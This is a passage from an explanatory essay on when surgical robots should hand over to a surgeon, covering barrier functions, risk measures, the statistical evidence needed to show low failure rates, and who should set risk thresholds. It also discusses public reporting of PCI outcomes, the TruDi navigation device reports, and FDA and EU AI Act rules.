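3. The system is useful only in the cases in which it acts.
4. The system's skill, its uncertainty score, the fallback and the task all stay the same.

If all four hold, extra caution always makes the system less useful. In the gallbladder table, lowering the threshold from 3% to 1.3% prevents 20 wrong cuts by the robot but leaves the surgeon with 1,000 more operations.

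Premise 1 is true of the robot's record but not of the patient, who can still be harmed after a handover. Premise 4 gives designers the most options. If engineers halved the robot's risk in every group of patients, it could perform the same 2,000 operations with half as many wrong cuts. Alternatively, it could also operate on the inflamed gallbladders, which would reduce the total loss from 3,300 to 2,650 points. A better fallback, such as a surgeon who is ready to do a partial removal, also makes handovers safer without any change to the robot. Designers can also change the task so that a surgeon identifies the tubes first and the robot only has to cut where the surgeon has pointed.

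Yee and colleagues found gains of this kind when they tested 31 designs in 16 simulated operations each. They counted a violation when the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point, which happens when the robot pushes too hard. In a full approach, the robot lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on the tissue, all without a violation.

| Design | Runs with a violation | Runs with a full approach |
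|---|---|---|
| Standard image network | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Large pre-trained model for medical robots | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Newer image network, not retrained | 1 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Newer image network, last block retrained | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Newer image network, last four blocks retrained | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Replacing the standard network with the newer one reduced violations and increased completed approaches. Retraining its last block seemed to increase both completed approaches and violations, but with so few runs, both differences could be due to chance. Retraining four blocks made both results worse. Both also worsened when the robot recalculated its plan after every movement instead of every three, a seemingly cautious change. Violations rose from 3 to 11, and completed approaches fell from 13 to 5.

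Better planning can also prevent needless refusals. *Resolution-Optimal Motion Planning for Steerable Needles* (2021) concerns needles that curve through the lung to reach a nodule while avoiding blood vessels. Some earlier planning programs could miss a safe path. A program that either finds a safe path or shows that none exists would turn away fewer patients without accepting a more dangerous route.

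### Forbidden zones and barrier functions

A forbidden zone is a region that the instrument must not enter, such as a sphere around the main bile duct. A control barrier function is a formula whose value is positive outside the zone and zero at its edge. The software uses it to limit how fast the instrument may approach. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) applies this rule to cutting around tumours in the gut wall:

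speed towards the zone ≤ α × (D − r)

The software limits an instrument's speed towards a danger zone to α(D − r), where D is the instrument's distance from the centre of the zone, r is the zone's radius and α is a constant. If α is 0.4 per second, the instrument may approach at up to 4 mm per second when it is 10 mm from the edge and 0.4 mm per second when it is 1 mm away. At the edge, it may not move any closer. Movements sideways or away are unrestricted. The software chooses the permitted movement closest to the policy's output, so it rarely interferes when the instrument is far from danger.

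A larger α lets the robot work closer to the zone at higher speed, but if α is too large, the arm may not slow down in time and the guarantee can fail. In simulation, the team deliberately put some points of the planned cut inside the protected margin, and the robot went around the margin.

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, added a barrier filter to learned policies and tested each combination in 60 simulated runs per task. In one task, the robot had to pick up a needle while avoiding a cylindrical zone in the way. Without the filter, a policy trained by trial and error with the help of demonstrations entered the zone in 98% of runs and never succeeded without entering it. With the filter, the robot never entered the zone and succeeded in 87% of runs, so it became both more cautious and more useful.

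A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations did much worse on the same task. The filter reduced its collision rate from 100% to 5%, but the filtered policy picked up the needle without a collision in only 12% of runs. When it had to move a block past a spherical zone, however, it succeeded in 97% of runs and had no collisions.

The filter corrects the next movement but does not plan a path around the obstacle, which may be why the results differ so much. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows simulated controllers getting stuck at the edges of obstacles, and reduces the problem by adjusting the controller and the filter together. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) instead builds the constraint into the training of a policy that shares control with a person, but does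 not claim this works better than a filter.

In Hu and colleagues' trials on a research version of the da Vinci, the policy entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none with it. A second barrier in their software keeps the robot near positions from the demonstrations, where the software's model of the arm's motion is most reliable. The safety proof assumes that this model's error never exceeds the largest error the team measured, which a finite number of trials can't establish. People also placed the zones by hand, and Hu and colleagues leave finding them from camera images to future work.

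### Limiting the probability of harm

A chance constraint sets the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe, and the software turns it into a distance. Suppose the robot's estimate of the duct's position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. To have a 99.9% chance of staying clear of the duct's edge, the robot must plan to stay 3.09 standard deviations away, or about 1.5 mm. If blood blurs the picture and the standard deviation rises to 2 mm, the margin grows to 6.2 mm. With 4 mm of space to work in, the robot can continue when the picture is clear but has to stop or look again when it is blurred. Better measurement lets the robot do more work at the same level of risk.

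In *VisionSafeEnhanced VPC*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used this method on a commercial surgical robot to keep an instrument within the camera's view. They report that the instrument stayed visible more than 99.9% of the time and that, compared with other methods, tracking errors fell by over 77% under uncertainty and control effort fell by more than a factor of ten. The results show that the method can reduce movement, but they do not show that it can make cutting safe, because the robot moved only the camera.

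Small risks also add up. In one rabbit, Yee and colleagues' policy controlled the instruments for 34 seconds at five decisions a second, or about 170 decisions. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing a boundary, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 16%. A designer who wants to limit the risk over the whole operation has to set a much stricter limit for each decision.

### Penalizing the worst outcomes

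A chance constraint counts a scratch and a severed duct equally, as one violation each. Conditional value at risk accounts for severity by averaging the loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. The table compares two hypothetical ways of dissecting a gallbladder in 1,000 patients.

| | Dissect close to the gallbladder | Dissect close to the ducts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 50 lose 10 points each | 4 lose 100 points each, 40 lose 2.5 points each |
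| Chance of harm | 5% | 4.4% |
| Average loss per patient | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Average loss among the worst 10 patients | 10 points | 41.5 points |

Both options have the same average loss, and a 5% chance constraint permits both. Conditional value at risk is clearly lower for staying close to the gallbladder, because no patient treated that way has a severe injury. *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (2023) describes the measure as more risk-averse than a chance constraint for this reason.

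Conditional value at risk can be too cautious when used alone. Suppose staying close to the gallbladder also takes longer, which adds 1 point to every patient's loss. The average loss among the worst ten rises only to 11 points, so this method still scores better on the measure, but the total loss rises from 500 to 1,500 points. *Risk-Aware Decision Making in Service Robots to Minimize Risk of Patient Falls* (2020) therefore combines conditional value at risk with the average loss. Its example is a hospital robot that could drain its battery by responding to every slight risk and then be unable to help a patient in real danger.

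In some tasks, a system can avoid the worst outcomes with little loss of performance. *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras, 2022) tested a method for driving an autonomous vehicle aggressively through a cluttered course. The method had significantly fewer collisions than the standard one, at about the same lap time. The worst losses would be harder to estimate in surgery because serious injuries are rare in the data. At a duct injury rate of 0.3%, 1,000 operations contain about three such injuries, and a system trained on records without any would underestimate the worst losses.

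### Holding tissue and cutting it

A robot can tolerate failure at a step it can repeat. If a grasp fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, three attempts in a row will fail only 0.1% of the time. SRT-H corrected its own slips this way. Retrying helps less when every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a grasper that is too small for a swollen gallbladder.

A single handover threshold for grasping and cutting would therefore work badly. Suppose an operation includes 20 grasps, each with a 5% chance of an error that loses 2 points, and one cut where an error loses 100. With a threshold of 1.3%, the robot calls a surgeon before every grasp and loses about 20 points. With a threshold of 6%, it does the grasps itself, with an expected loss of 2 points, but it will also cut a duct when the risk of error is 5%. The handover formula gives a threshold of over 50% for these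 grasps and 1.3% for the cut, so the robot can do nearly all the grasping and still hand over any cut with more than a 1.3% risk of error.

Yee and colleagues applied a similar principle to the electric current. Before using their policy on live animals, they required a false-firing rate below 5% and a missed-firing rate below 30% on recorded operations. The policy's rates were 1.9% and 3.2%. The looser limit for missed firing makes sense because the surgeon can still divide tissue the robot leaves uncut.

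A hospital could also limit the robot to holding tissue. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) describes a learned policy that grasped and stretched the bowel in live pigs while a person controlled another instrument. But pulling the gallbladder in the wrong direction can line up the main bile duct with the cystic duct and make them look like one tube, so an error in a reversible step can lead to an error in an irreversible step.

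### Combining an ensemble with a barrier

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined two safeguards in a simulator. The first was an ensemble of diffusion policies, each of which starts with a random movement and removes the randomness step by step until the movement is usable. The ensemble was meant to detect unfamiliar situations and return control to the surgeon. If it missed a problem, the second safeguard, a barrier function, was meant to keep the needle inside a safe region.

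The robot had to push a needle into a practice pad. About 100 demonstrations served for training and 33 for validation, all generated by a program that knew the exact positions of the needle and the entry point. The team then disturbed the task in four ways:

| Disturbance | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 12 | Dropped at step 8, detected at step 30 |
| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Detected throughout |
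| Pad moved during the approach | 9 | Often still familiar to the policy, which adjusted |
| Pad moved after the needle went in | 27 | Detected at about step 70, after the move |

The delay between the dropped needle and the alarm is a concern. The robot replanned every four steps, so it made at least five new plans before the alarm. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the needle was mostly hidden from the camera. They also gave the detector the highest uncertainty across all runs at each step, so the results don't show how many individual runs would have raised an alarm.

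The ensemble can also cause needless handovers. If the needle could pass an obstacle on either side, the networks might disagree about which way to go even though both routes are good. If a designer raises the threshold to avoid these handovers, the system may also fail to hand over when it should.

Neither safeguard controlled the robot during these runs. The team displayed the alarms but let the policy continue, and tested the barrier afterwards on a recorded path. The simulator could run the necessary control loop at most once a second, whereas the research da Vinci accepts at least 100 commands a second. On the recorded path, the barrier kept the needle inside an ellipsoid that the team had placed by hand. Empleo and colleagues point out that the barrier could stay active while the surgeon steers, which would also make the fallback safer.

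### A boundary around the wrong tube

Barriers and chance constraints protect a region, but a person or the software must first identify the structure there. Suppose the software mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct. It then places the forbidden zone around the cystic duct and allows the scissors to cut the main duct. The barrier function stays positive throughout, and the log records no violation.

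If a robot chooses the wrong tube in 1% of operations and slips into the main duct in another 0.5%, a perfect barrier around the chosen zone prevents only the slips, lowering the risk from 1.5% to 1%. The benefit could be even smaller, because Way, Stewart and colleagues blamed faulty technique for only 3% of the duct injuries by surgeons that they examined. If robots failed in the same proportions, a perfect barrier would prevent about 3% of duct injuries, though a robot may well slip more often than a surgeon.

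A chance constraint doesn't protect against misidentified anatomy if it allows only for errors in position. The software may calculate a 99.9% probability that a tube lies within a millimetre of where it appears and still misidentify the tube. Conditional value at risk has the same limitation if the model behind it gives misidentification no probability.

A planned stop at the critical view would let a surgeon catch the error before the robot cuts, but only if the surgeon doesn't make the same mistake.

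### How many operations would prove a low failure rate

SRT-H's eight successes in eight attempts say little about rare failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight successes, p is 31% at 95% confidence. The earlier figure of 25% is for 90% confidence. For more than about 30 cases, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons estimate the upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases.

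| Cases without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Chance that a robot with a true rate of 0.1% gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 229 | 1.3% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |

A robot would need about 1,000 operations without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 0.3%, the surgeon's assumed risk in the running example. Even a robot three times as safe would probably fail at least once in those 1,000 operations. After one failure, the requirement rises to about 1,580 operations.

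The cases also have to resemble those the robot will handle. If only 100 of the 1,000 gallbladders are badly scarred, the limit for scarred ones is 3%, not 0.3%. Updating the software weakens the evidence further, because the earlier successes came from a different version.

Upper limits can also overstate risk, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining them compounds the overstatement. Suppose a robot completes 100 procedures of 17 tasks each without a failure. The upper limit on the risk of failure is 3% for each task, and combining the 17 limits as if they were independent risks gives 40% for the whole procedure. Calculated directly from the 100 procedures, the limit for the whole procedure is only 3%.

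*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends using all existing knowledge of the risk instead of relying on a deliberately conservative limit. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a distribution of plausible rates chosen before seeing the data. But with eight cases, the choice of prior largely determines the answer. Two standard priors meant to assume very little give average failure rates of 10% and 5.6%. A prior based on 3 injuries in 1,000 operations by surgeons gives 0.3%, but that figure mostly reflects the surgeons' record and provides almost no information about the robot.

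### Evidence before the thousandth operation

Developers can run thousands of simulated operations without risk to patients, but the results put a bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. Yee and colleagues' chosen design had violations in 3 of 16 simulated runs, but none in about 18 minutes of control on a rabbit cadaver or in the live animals. Their simulator apparently overestimated this kind of failure, and another could underestimate it. Yee and colleagues used theirs to compare designs, which requires only that it rank them correctly.

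Near misses provide information sooner because they are more common than injuries. If a robot comes dangerously close to the duct in 3% of operations, about 100 operations are enough to notice, long before an injury is likely. In the rabbits, the shaft never strayed more than 0.84 mm from its entry point while the policy controlled the robot, against a limit of 5 mm. Every reading above the limit that day occurred while a person was steering, perhaps during different movements. But when software misidentifies a duct, the instrument may follow its planned path perfectly, so developers would also have to count how often the software changes its labels for the tubes.

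In silent running, the software analyzes real operations and records what it would do while the surgeon operates. Gallbladder removal is common enough that researchers could collect 1,000 cases quickly. For a decision such as which tube to clip, they could compare the software's choice with the surgeon's and with the patient's outcome. Ten thousand operations would include about 30 duct injuries at the assumed rate, enough to see whether the software would have advised against the cut.

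Silent running is much weaker evidence about a robot's movements, because the robot's actions would change what the camera shows next. In Yee and colleagues' tests, retraining more of the image network brought the policy's movements closer to recorded demonstrations, but violations in simulation rose from 6% to 69%. A policy can therefore match surgeons' recorded movements more closely yet behave less safely when it controls the instruments.

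Staged testing lets developers find some of these faults before they hurt anyone. Yee and colleagues tested in simulation, then on a cadaver, and then on live rabbits. On the cadaver, the software meant to recognise the phase of the operation typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds, so the surgeon set the phase instead when they moved to the rabbits.

A hospital could continue in the same way with patients. The robot might begin by holding tissue, then cut ducts in clear anatomy after a surgeon has confirmed each one, and take on harder gallbladders only later. A robot that chooses the wrong tube in 1% of cases would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once in the first 300. The hospital would have to count every wrong choice, including those the surgeon stopped, because the surgeon's checks would otherwise hide the failures the trial is meant to find.

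## Whose attitude to risk, and which surgeon is the standard

A staged trial can show that a robot chooses the wrong tube in 1% of operations. Whether that is too often depends on how bad the injury is compared with a longer operation, and people can disagree about this even when they agree on every probability. The handover formula, f < h + D/E, combines the robot's chance of failure (f) and the surgeon's (h), which are matters of fact, with penalties for an error (E) and for a handover (D), which are largely judgements. Somebody has to set these penalties before the software can apply the formula.

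### Who could set the penalties

The patient has the strongest claim to set the attitude to risk, because the patient lives with the result. A patient who counts a bile duct injury as 50 points instead of 100 has a handover threshold of 2.3% instead of 1.3%. But few patients know what such an injury involves, and part of D falls on other people, such as the next patient on the list.

The operating surgeon knows what the injury does to people but may also have to face the family or a court, so some of the surgeon's caution is self-protection. A hospital can measure how long handovers take, but it has an interest in keeping operations on schedule. The manufacturer knows the software best and has to ship it with some value set. It earns money when hospitals use the robot and loses money when injuries make the news. A regulator has no stake in any single operation, but it can't know how quickly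 a surgeon reaches the console in each hospital.

The patient could say how heavily an injury counts, the hospital could measure the delay, and the regulator could set outer limits. Even then, the manufacturer's default would probably govern most operations, because few people change defaults.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes two ways to design AI systems that act for a user. The system can be a proxy that copies the user's attitude to risk, or its developers can set or tightly limit its attitude themselves. The proxy design is awkward for a surgical robot because the surgeon uses the robot but the patient bears the risk. The robot would copy the surgeon's attitude, and the surgeon may not weigh the outcomes as the patient does.

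### The protective stoma

*Risk taking propensity* (Mackay, Clark and colleagues, 2022) compared surgeons, nurses and patients in Brisbane on a decision in rectal cancer surgery. After removing the diseased bowel, the surgeon joins the ends, and the join may leak. To protect it, the surgeon can make a diverting ileostomy, a temporary opening in the abdomen through which the small bowel empties into a bag. The patient then needs a second operation to close it.

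Participants answered questions about the risks they take in daily life, which gave a score from 12 to 60. They also named the leak risk at which they thought it would be reasonable to give every patient the opening, called a stoma. Finally, they said whether they would gamble any of their remaining years of life to avoid having one.

| | Surgeons (20) | Nurses (30) | Patients (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
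| Average risk-taking score | 26.8 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Average leak risk at which a stoma is reasonable | 15% | 28% | 25% |
| Would gamble some life to avoid a stoma when the leak risk is 5% | 60% | 20% | 13% |
| Would gamble some life to avoid a stoma when the leak risk is 15% | 15% | 7% | 11% |

The surgeons took the most risks in their own lives but wanted the protective stoma at the lowest risk of a leak. A treatment threshold of 15% means that protecting one patient who would otherwise leak is worth 5.7 needless stomas, while a threshold of 25% means it is worth three. At a leak risk of 20%, the average surgeon in the study would make the stoma, but the average patient would not want it.

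Mackay and colleagues suggest that surgeons feel personally responsible for a leak, but they did not test this. Surgeons also see everything that follows a leak, whereas 46% of the patients had no previous knowledge of stomas. The patients were also 15 years older on average. Better information might have brought their answers closer to the surgeons', but the nurses knew about stomas and still had the highest threshold.

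The patients' thresholds also varied widely. Their standard deviation was 30 percentage points, larger than their average, so a robot set to 25% would suit few of them. Surgeons' willingness to gamble fell sharply when the leak risk rose from 5% to 15%, but patients' hardly changed. Many patients may have been reacting to the idea of a stoma more than to the leak risk.

Among surgeons, personality does seem to affect decisions as expected. Mackay and colleagues cite a study by MacDermid and others in which surgeons with a greater taste for risk were less likely to make a stoma. But the Brisbane study included only 20 surgeons from one city, so it can't show how far surgeons and patients differ elsewhere. It still gives developers good reason to ask about particular outcomes rather than infer a threshold from how daring someone is in daily life.

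### One operation or ten thousand

Even if a patient and surgeon agreed about a single operation, their choice might be a poor policy for thousands of operations. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls the underlying difficulty the moral proxy problem. A machine that bears no moral responsibility decides on behalf of people, and it is often unclear which people. It could represent the individual who would otherwise have decided, or the designers and regulators who determine how every copy behaves.

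In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will save one person for certain. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second would save more people on average, 1.5 rather than 1, but Thoma argues that choosing the certain rescue is neither irrational nor immoral.

Suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once, and the outcomes are independent. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. The cautious policy is therefore almost sure to save fewer people. Thoma concludes that a machine acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral, meaning that it maximizes expected value, while one acting for an individual should sometimes be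 allowed to choose the safer option.

The same reasoning applies to the duct. When the anatomy is clear and the risk of injury is 1% for the robot and 0.3% for the surgeon, the robot's cut loses 1 point on average and a handover loses 1.3. A patient might still prefer the surgeon, accepting the small, certain loss from a handover to lower the chance of a serious injury. Over 10,000 operations, the robot would cause about 100 injuries and lose 10,000 points. Handing over every time would lead to about 30 injuries and lose 13,000 points, 10,000 of them from the handovers themselves. If the operations are independent, the chance that the robot loses more points than handing over is about 21% over 100 operations and about 0.4% over 10,000.

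Patients may still be right to fear the injury. If they rate it at 200 points, the robot's total rises to 20,000 and the surgeon's to 16,000, so handing over to the surgeon is better whether there is one patient or 10,000. Repeating the choice across many patients weakens the case only for what Thoma calls pure risk aversion, which is caution beyond what the badness of the outcomes explains. A developer who hears a patient say "I'd rather have the surgeon" has to find out whether the patient's reason is how bad the injury would be or pure risk aversion.

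### Objections to the policy view

Thoma's calculation relies on independent outcomes, but copies of one program have the same faults. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the robot's true risk of injury is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 5.5% because the software misreads a common kind of anatomy. The average risk is still 1%. But over 10,000 operations there is a 10% chance of about 550 injuries, and adding more operations does not reduce that chance. A hospital could limit the damage by stopping the robot after the first few injuries, so the case for risk neutrality is much stronger when someone monitors the results.

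The gamble's advantage may also be so small that it could easily do worse even over many repetitions. Thoma mentions a version in which the chance of saving three people is 34%, so the expected number saved is 1.02. Over 100 rescues, the gamble would do worse than the certain rescue about 46% of the time. That chance would fall below 5% only after roughly 14,000 rescues.

Another objection is that adding up points treats many small losses as equal to a few terrible ones. In the example with 10,000 operations, the robot injures 70 more people to spare everyone a handover. Some people think no number of short delays can justify a severed duct. But a longer anaesthetic also carries some risk. Every patient in the example also faces the same odds beforehand, which makes the exchange easier to defend than one where some people take the risk and others benefit.

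Patients may also not have consented to the policy. Thoma gives weight to the liberal idea that individuals should decide for themselves where reasonable people disagree, which would favour a risk setting that each user can change. For cases where nobody can find out what the individual wants, Thoma considers the principle of adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. In surgery, this principle may not make clear what to do, because caution can favour acting when an artery is bleeding.

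Surgeons complicate the division between individuals and policymakers. Thoma notes that people who face the same risky choice very often may have reason to be risk-neutral about each instance. A surgeon who removes 200 gallbladders a year faces thousands of these choices in a career, but makes each one for a patient who faces it only once.

Under either view, somebody may have to answer for a choice they would not have made. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, Thoma (2021) thinks it unfair to blame a user for an action that makes sense only as part of a policy, and equally unfair to blame a designer for the total harm when each machine followed its user's cautious attitude to risk. Thoma allows that the right view may depend on the context.

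### Which surgeon the machine has to match

A hospital that has agreed on the penalties still needs something to compare the robot with. Suppose the robot cuts the main bile duct in 0.6% of operations on a certain kind of gallbladder. The table gives invented losses for four alternatives. It leaves out handovers because the hospital is deciding who should do the operation from the start.

| Standard | Expected loss without the robot | Is the robot better, at 0.6 points? |
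|---|---|---|
| Best surgeon | 0.1 points | No |
| Average surgeon | 0.3 points | No |
| Surgeon available that night | 0.8 points | Yes |
| No operation | 5 points | Yes |

The average surgeon is the easiest standard to measure, and it is close to the ambition Thoma describes for such machines, which is to make decisions about as good as a typical person's, or better. But each patient is treated by a particular surgeon, so a robot that just beats the average would leave some patients worse off if it replaced surgeons who are better than it is.

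Requiring a robot to match the best surgeon avoids this, but it would keep out machines that could help most patients, since the best surgeon can't operate on everyone. The standard makes sense only for patients who could get that surgeon, perhaps by waiting or travelling. For them, the best surgeon is also the available one, and the comparison should include the wait.

For the patient on the table, the surgeon actually available is the right comparison, and the handover formula uses it. The same robot may therefore be good enough at night but not in the morning, or in one hospital but not another. A political objection is that if a robot only has to beat the local surgeon, the standard will be lowest where surgeons are weakest, and those hospitals will have less reason to recruit or train better ones. A regulator could address this by setting a minimum that every robot must meet and letting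 hospitals use the local comparison above it.

"No operation" is the lowest standard, and is relevant only if no surgeon can come in time. A robot that failed in 2% of operations would beat it in the table, although it would be more than twice as dangerous as the weakest surgeon listed. The standard also stops applying once an operation has begun, because the patient already has the incisions. The alternatives then are to stop, wait for help or do a partial removal.

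### Should the machine hold the threshold?

Some people might conclude from the research on overconfidence that surgeons should not decide when to cut at all. Their argument could run like this:

1. Surgeons are overconfident.
2. Overconfidence makes them cut when they should stop.
3. A machine can estimate the risk more accurately.
4. Whoever estimates the risk best should decide how much risk to accept.

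The machine should therefore hold the threshold, and the surgeon should not be able to override it.

The evidence supports the opening premise for leaks from bowel joins but not for deaths, and nobody has tested it for bile ducts. A defender of the argument can reply that the important injuries are those caused by misidentified ducts, and that surgeons were confident in many of those cases.

An overconfident surgeon might not cut too readily, because the critical view of safety applies however certain the surgeon feels. In Brisbane, the people most willing to take risks wanted the most protection. Surgeons who do operate too often may be overestimating the operation's benefit rather than their own skill.

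The premise about machines is the weakest at present. Risk calculators are slightly better than surgeons at ranking patients by their risk of death in the weeks after an operation. For the decision to clip, however, the software that checked the critical view was wrong about half the times it confirmed the view, and the activity-recognition software gave no lower confidence scores to activities missing from its training data. The premise could become true, and a developer could test it by comparing the software's estimates with the surgeon's on the same recorded operations.

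The last premise would fail even if machines could predict risk perfectly, because a threshold also depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised. A correct estimate of a 2% risk of injury doesn't establish that 2% is too much, and accurate prediction isn't enough reason to let software decide that for other people.

People could agree on the penalties before the operation, when nobody is tired or committed to a plan, and the machine could apply them during it. This has some appeal because surgeons in the experiments with risk calculators revised their estimates without changing their recommendations. The surgeon may still have information that the software lacks, so a total ban on overriding would be hard to defend. A hospital could let surgeons override a stop but require them to give a reason, and compare the results of overridden and accepted stops.

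### When results are published

Thresholds also change when the decision maker has to answer for the result. Mackay and colleagues cite research in which surgeons' personality affected their next decision about a bowel join only after events such as criticism at a departmental audit meeting. The largest body of evidence comes from American states that publish the death rates of heart specialists' patients.

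Most of the evidence on public reporting concerns percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a doctor opens a blocked heart artery through a tube inserted into a blood vessel. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared older patients with heart attacks in three states that published results and seven that did not. In 2010, 37.7% of patients received PCI in the reporting states and 42.7% in the others. Among patients in cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock (in which the heart can't pump enough blood), the figures were 41.5% and 46.7%.

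When Massachusetts began reporting partway through the study, its PCI rate barely changed, from 40.6% to 41.1%, while the rate in non-reporting states rose from 41.8% to 45.6%. If reporting had an effect there, it held back an increase rather than causing a fall. Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall deaths between reporting and non-reporting states, which could mean that many of the missing procedures would have done little good.

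A later, less reassuring analysis found more hospital deaths from heart attacks in states with public reporting, according to *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions* (Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt, 2018). Patients who received PCI did better in those states, but those who did not did worse. Moving the sickest patients from the treated group to the untreated one, with no extra deaths, could produce both differences but not the higher total.

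Doctors say that publishing their results affects their decisions. In a survey of specialists in New York and Massachusetts that Wang and colleagues cite, 65% had turned down PCI at least twice because a bad result would have counted against them. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said that, given two operations of equal risk, they would be less likely to perform the one whose results the state published. The patient's interests were the same in both cases, so the surgeons' threshold for operating must have included a penalty to themselves.

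In 2006, New York stopped counting patients in shock in its public reporting. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that these patients then became 28% more likely to receive PCI in New York and 9% more likely in four comparison states. Their risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and 9% in the comparison states. This is the best evidence that reporting had been keeping useful treatment from patients, though doctors may also have begun to record milder cases as shock once doing so kept them out of the statistics. Wang and colleagues report signs that doctors exaggerated how ill patients were in states with public reporting.

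A similar change in New York had no visible effect. In 2010, the state stopped counting some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) found that cardiac arrest patients in New York were 21% less likely to receive PCI than those in other states before the change, and 18% less likely afterwards. The exemption covered only some of these patients, which might have diluted any effect, but the result suggests that reporting was not the only reason for New York's lower rate.

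Experience in London suggests otherwise. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) summarizes their group's study of more than 120,000 PCI patients. After Britain began publishing individual doctors' results in 2012, deaths within 30 days fell by 35%, and the group saw no sign that doctors were avoiding high-risk cases. The patients had become older and sicker over the years. However, the study included only people who received PCI, so it could not count those doctors had turned away. Kelham and colleagues suggest that doctors in the National Health Service may feel less pressure from published results than American doctors, whose patients may have more choice.

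Together, the studies make it likely that publishing results made American doctors more reluctant to treat the sickest patients, though how much more depended on the rules. One remedy that Wang and colleagues discuss is to publish results for everyone with a disease, whether or not they received the procedure. For a surgical robot, that would mean including the patients whose operations a surgeon took over.

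### TruDi

Software already influences surgeons' judgement of where it is safe to work. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points the surgeon chooses. Reuters investigated the device in February 2026 (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

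The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the about three years that TruDi was on the market before the change. Since then it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

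The two stroke patients have sued in Texas. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set "as a goal only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology" before adding it to TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

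The reports can't settle the dispute. The number per year rose roughly ninefold, but nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after the change. If its use also grew ninefold, the rate per operation stayed the same. Hospitals may also have reported more readily once they heard of other cases. The FDA warns that its reports may lack detail, that several can describe one event, and that they can't establish blame by themselves. Surgeons also injure arteries without any navigation software. Investigators would need the recorded positions from each operation to find the cause, and would need to compare these operations with similar ones that used the older software.

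Even if the 80% goal existed, its meaning would depend on what the software had to get right and what happened when it was wrong. A robot that cut whenever it was 80% sure of a duct would lose 20 points per operation on average, far more than it would lose by handing over. A label that a surgeon always checks could be useful at 80%. TruDi leaves the decision to the surgeon, but a surgeon who trusts a wrong position on the screen will think a dangerous movement is safe. According to a court filing, a lawyer for one patient said the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

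### What the law requires

Most AI-equipped devices reach the American market without tests on patients because the manufacturer can cite a similar device that the FDA has already authorized, even one without AI. Researchers cited by Reuters linked 60 authorized AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorization. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules.

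The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers explain how people will use the device, report its performance with a measure of uncertainty, and describe its known limitations to users. The guidance is not binding, and it sets no failure rate at which a device must stop or call a surgeon.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on human control. Its Article 14 requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must state in the instructions. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, from July 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products,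 including many medical devices, that already need outside safety checks under other EU laws.

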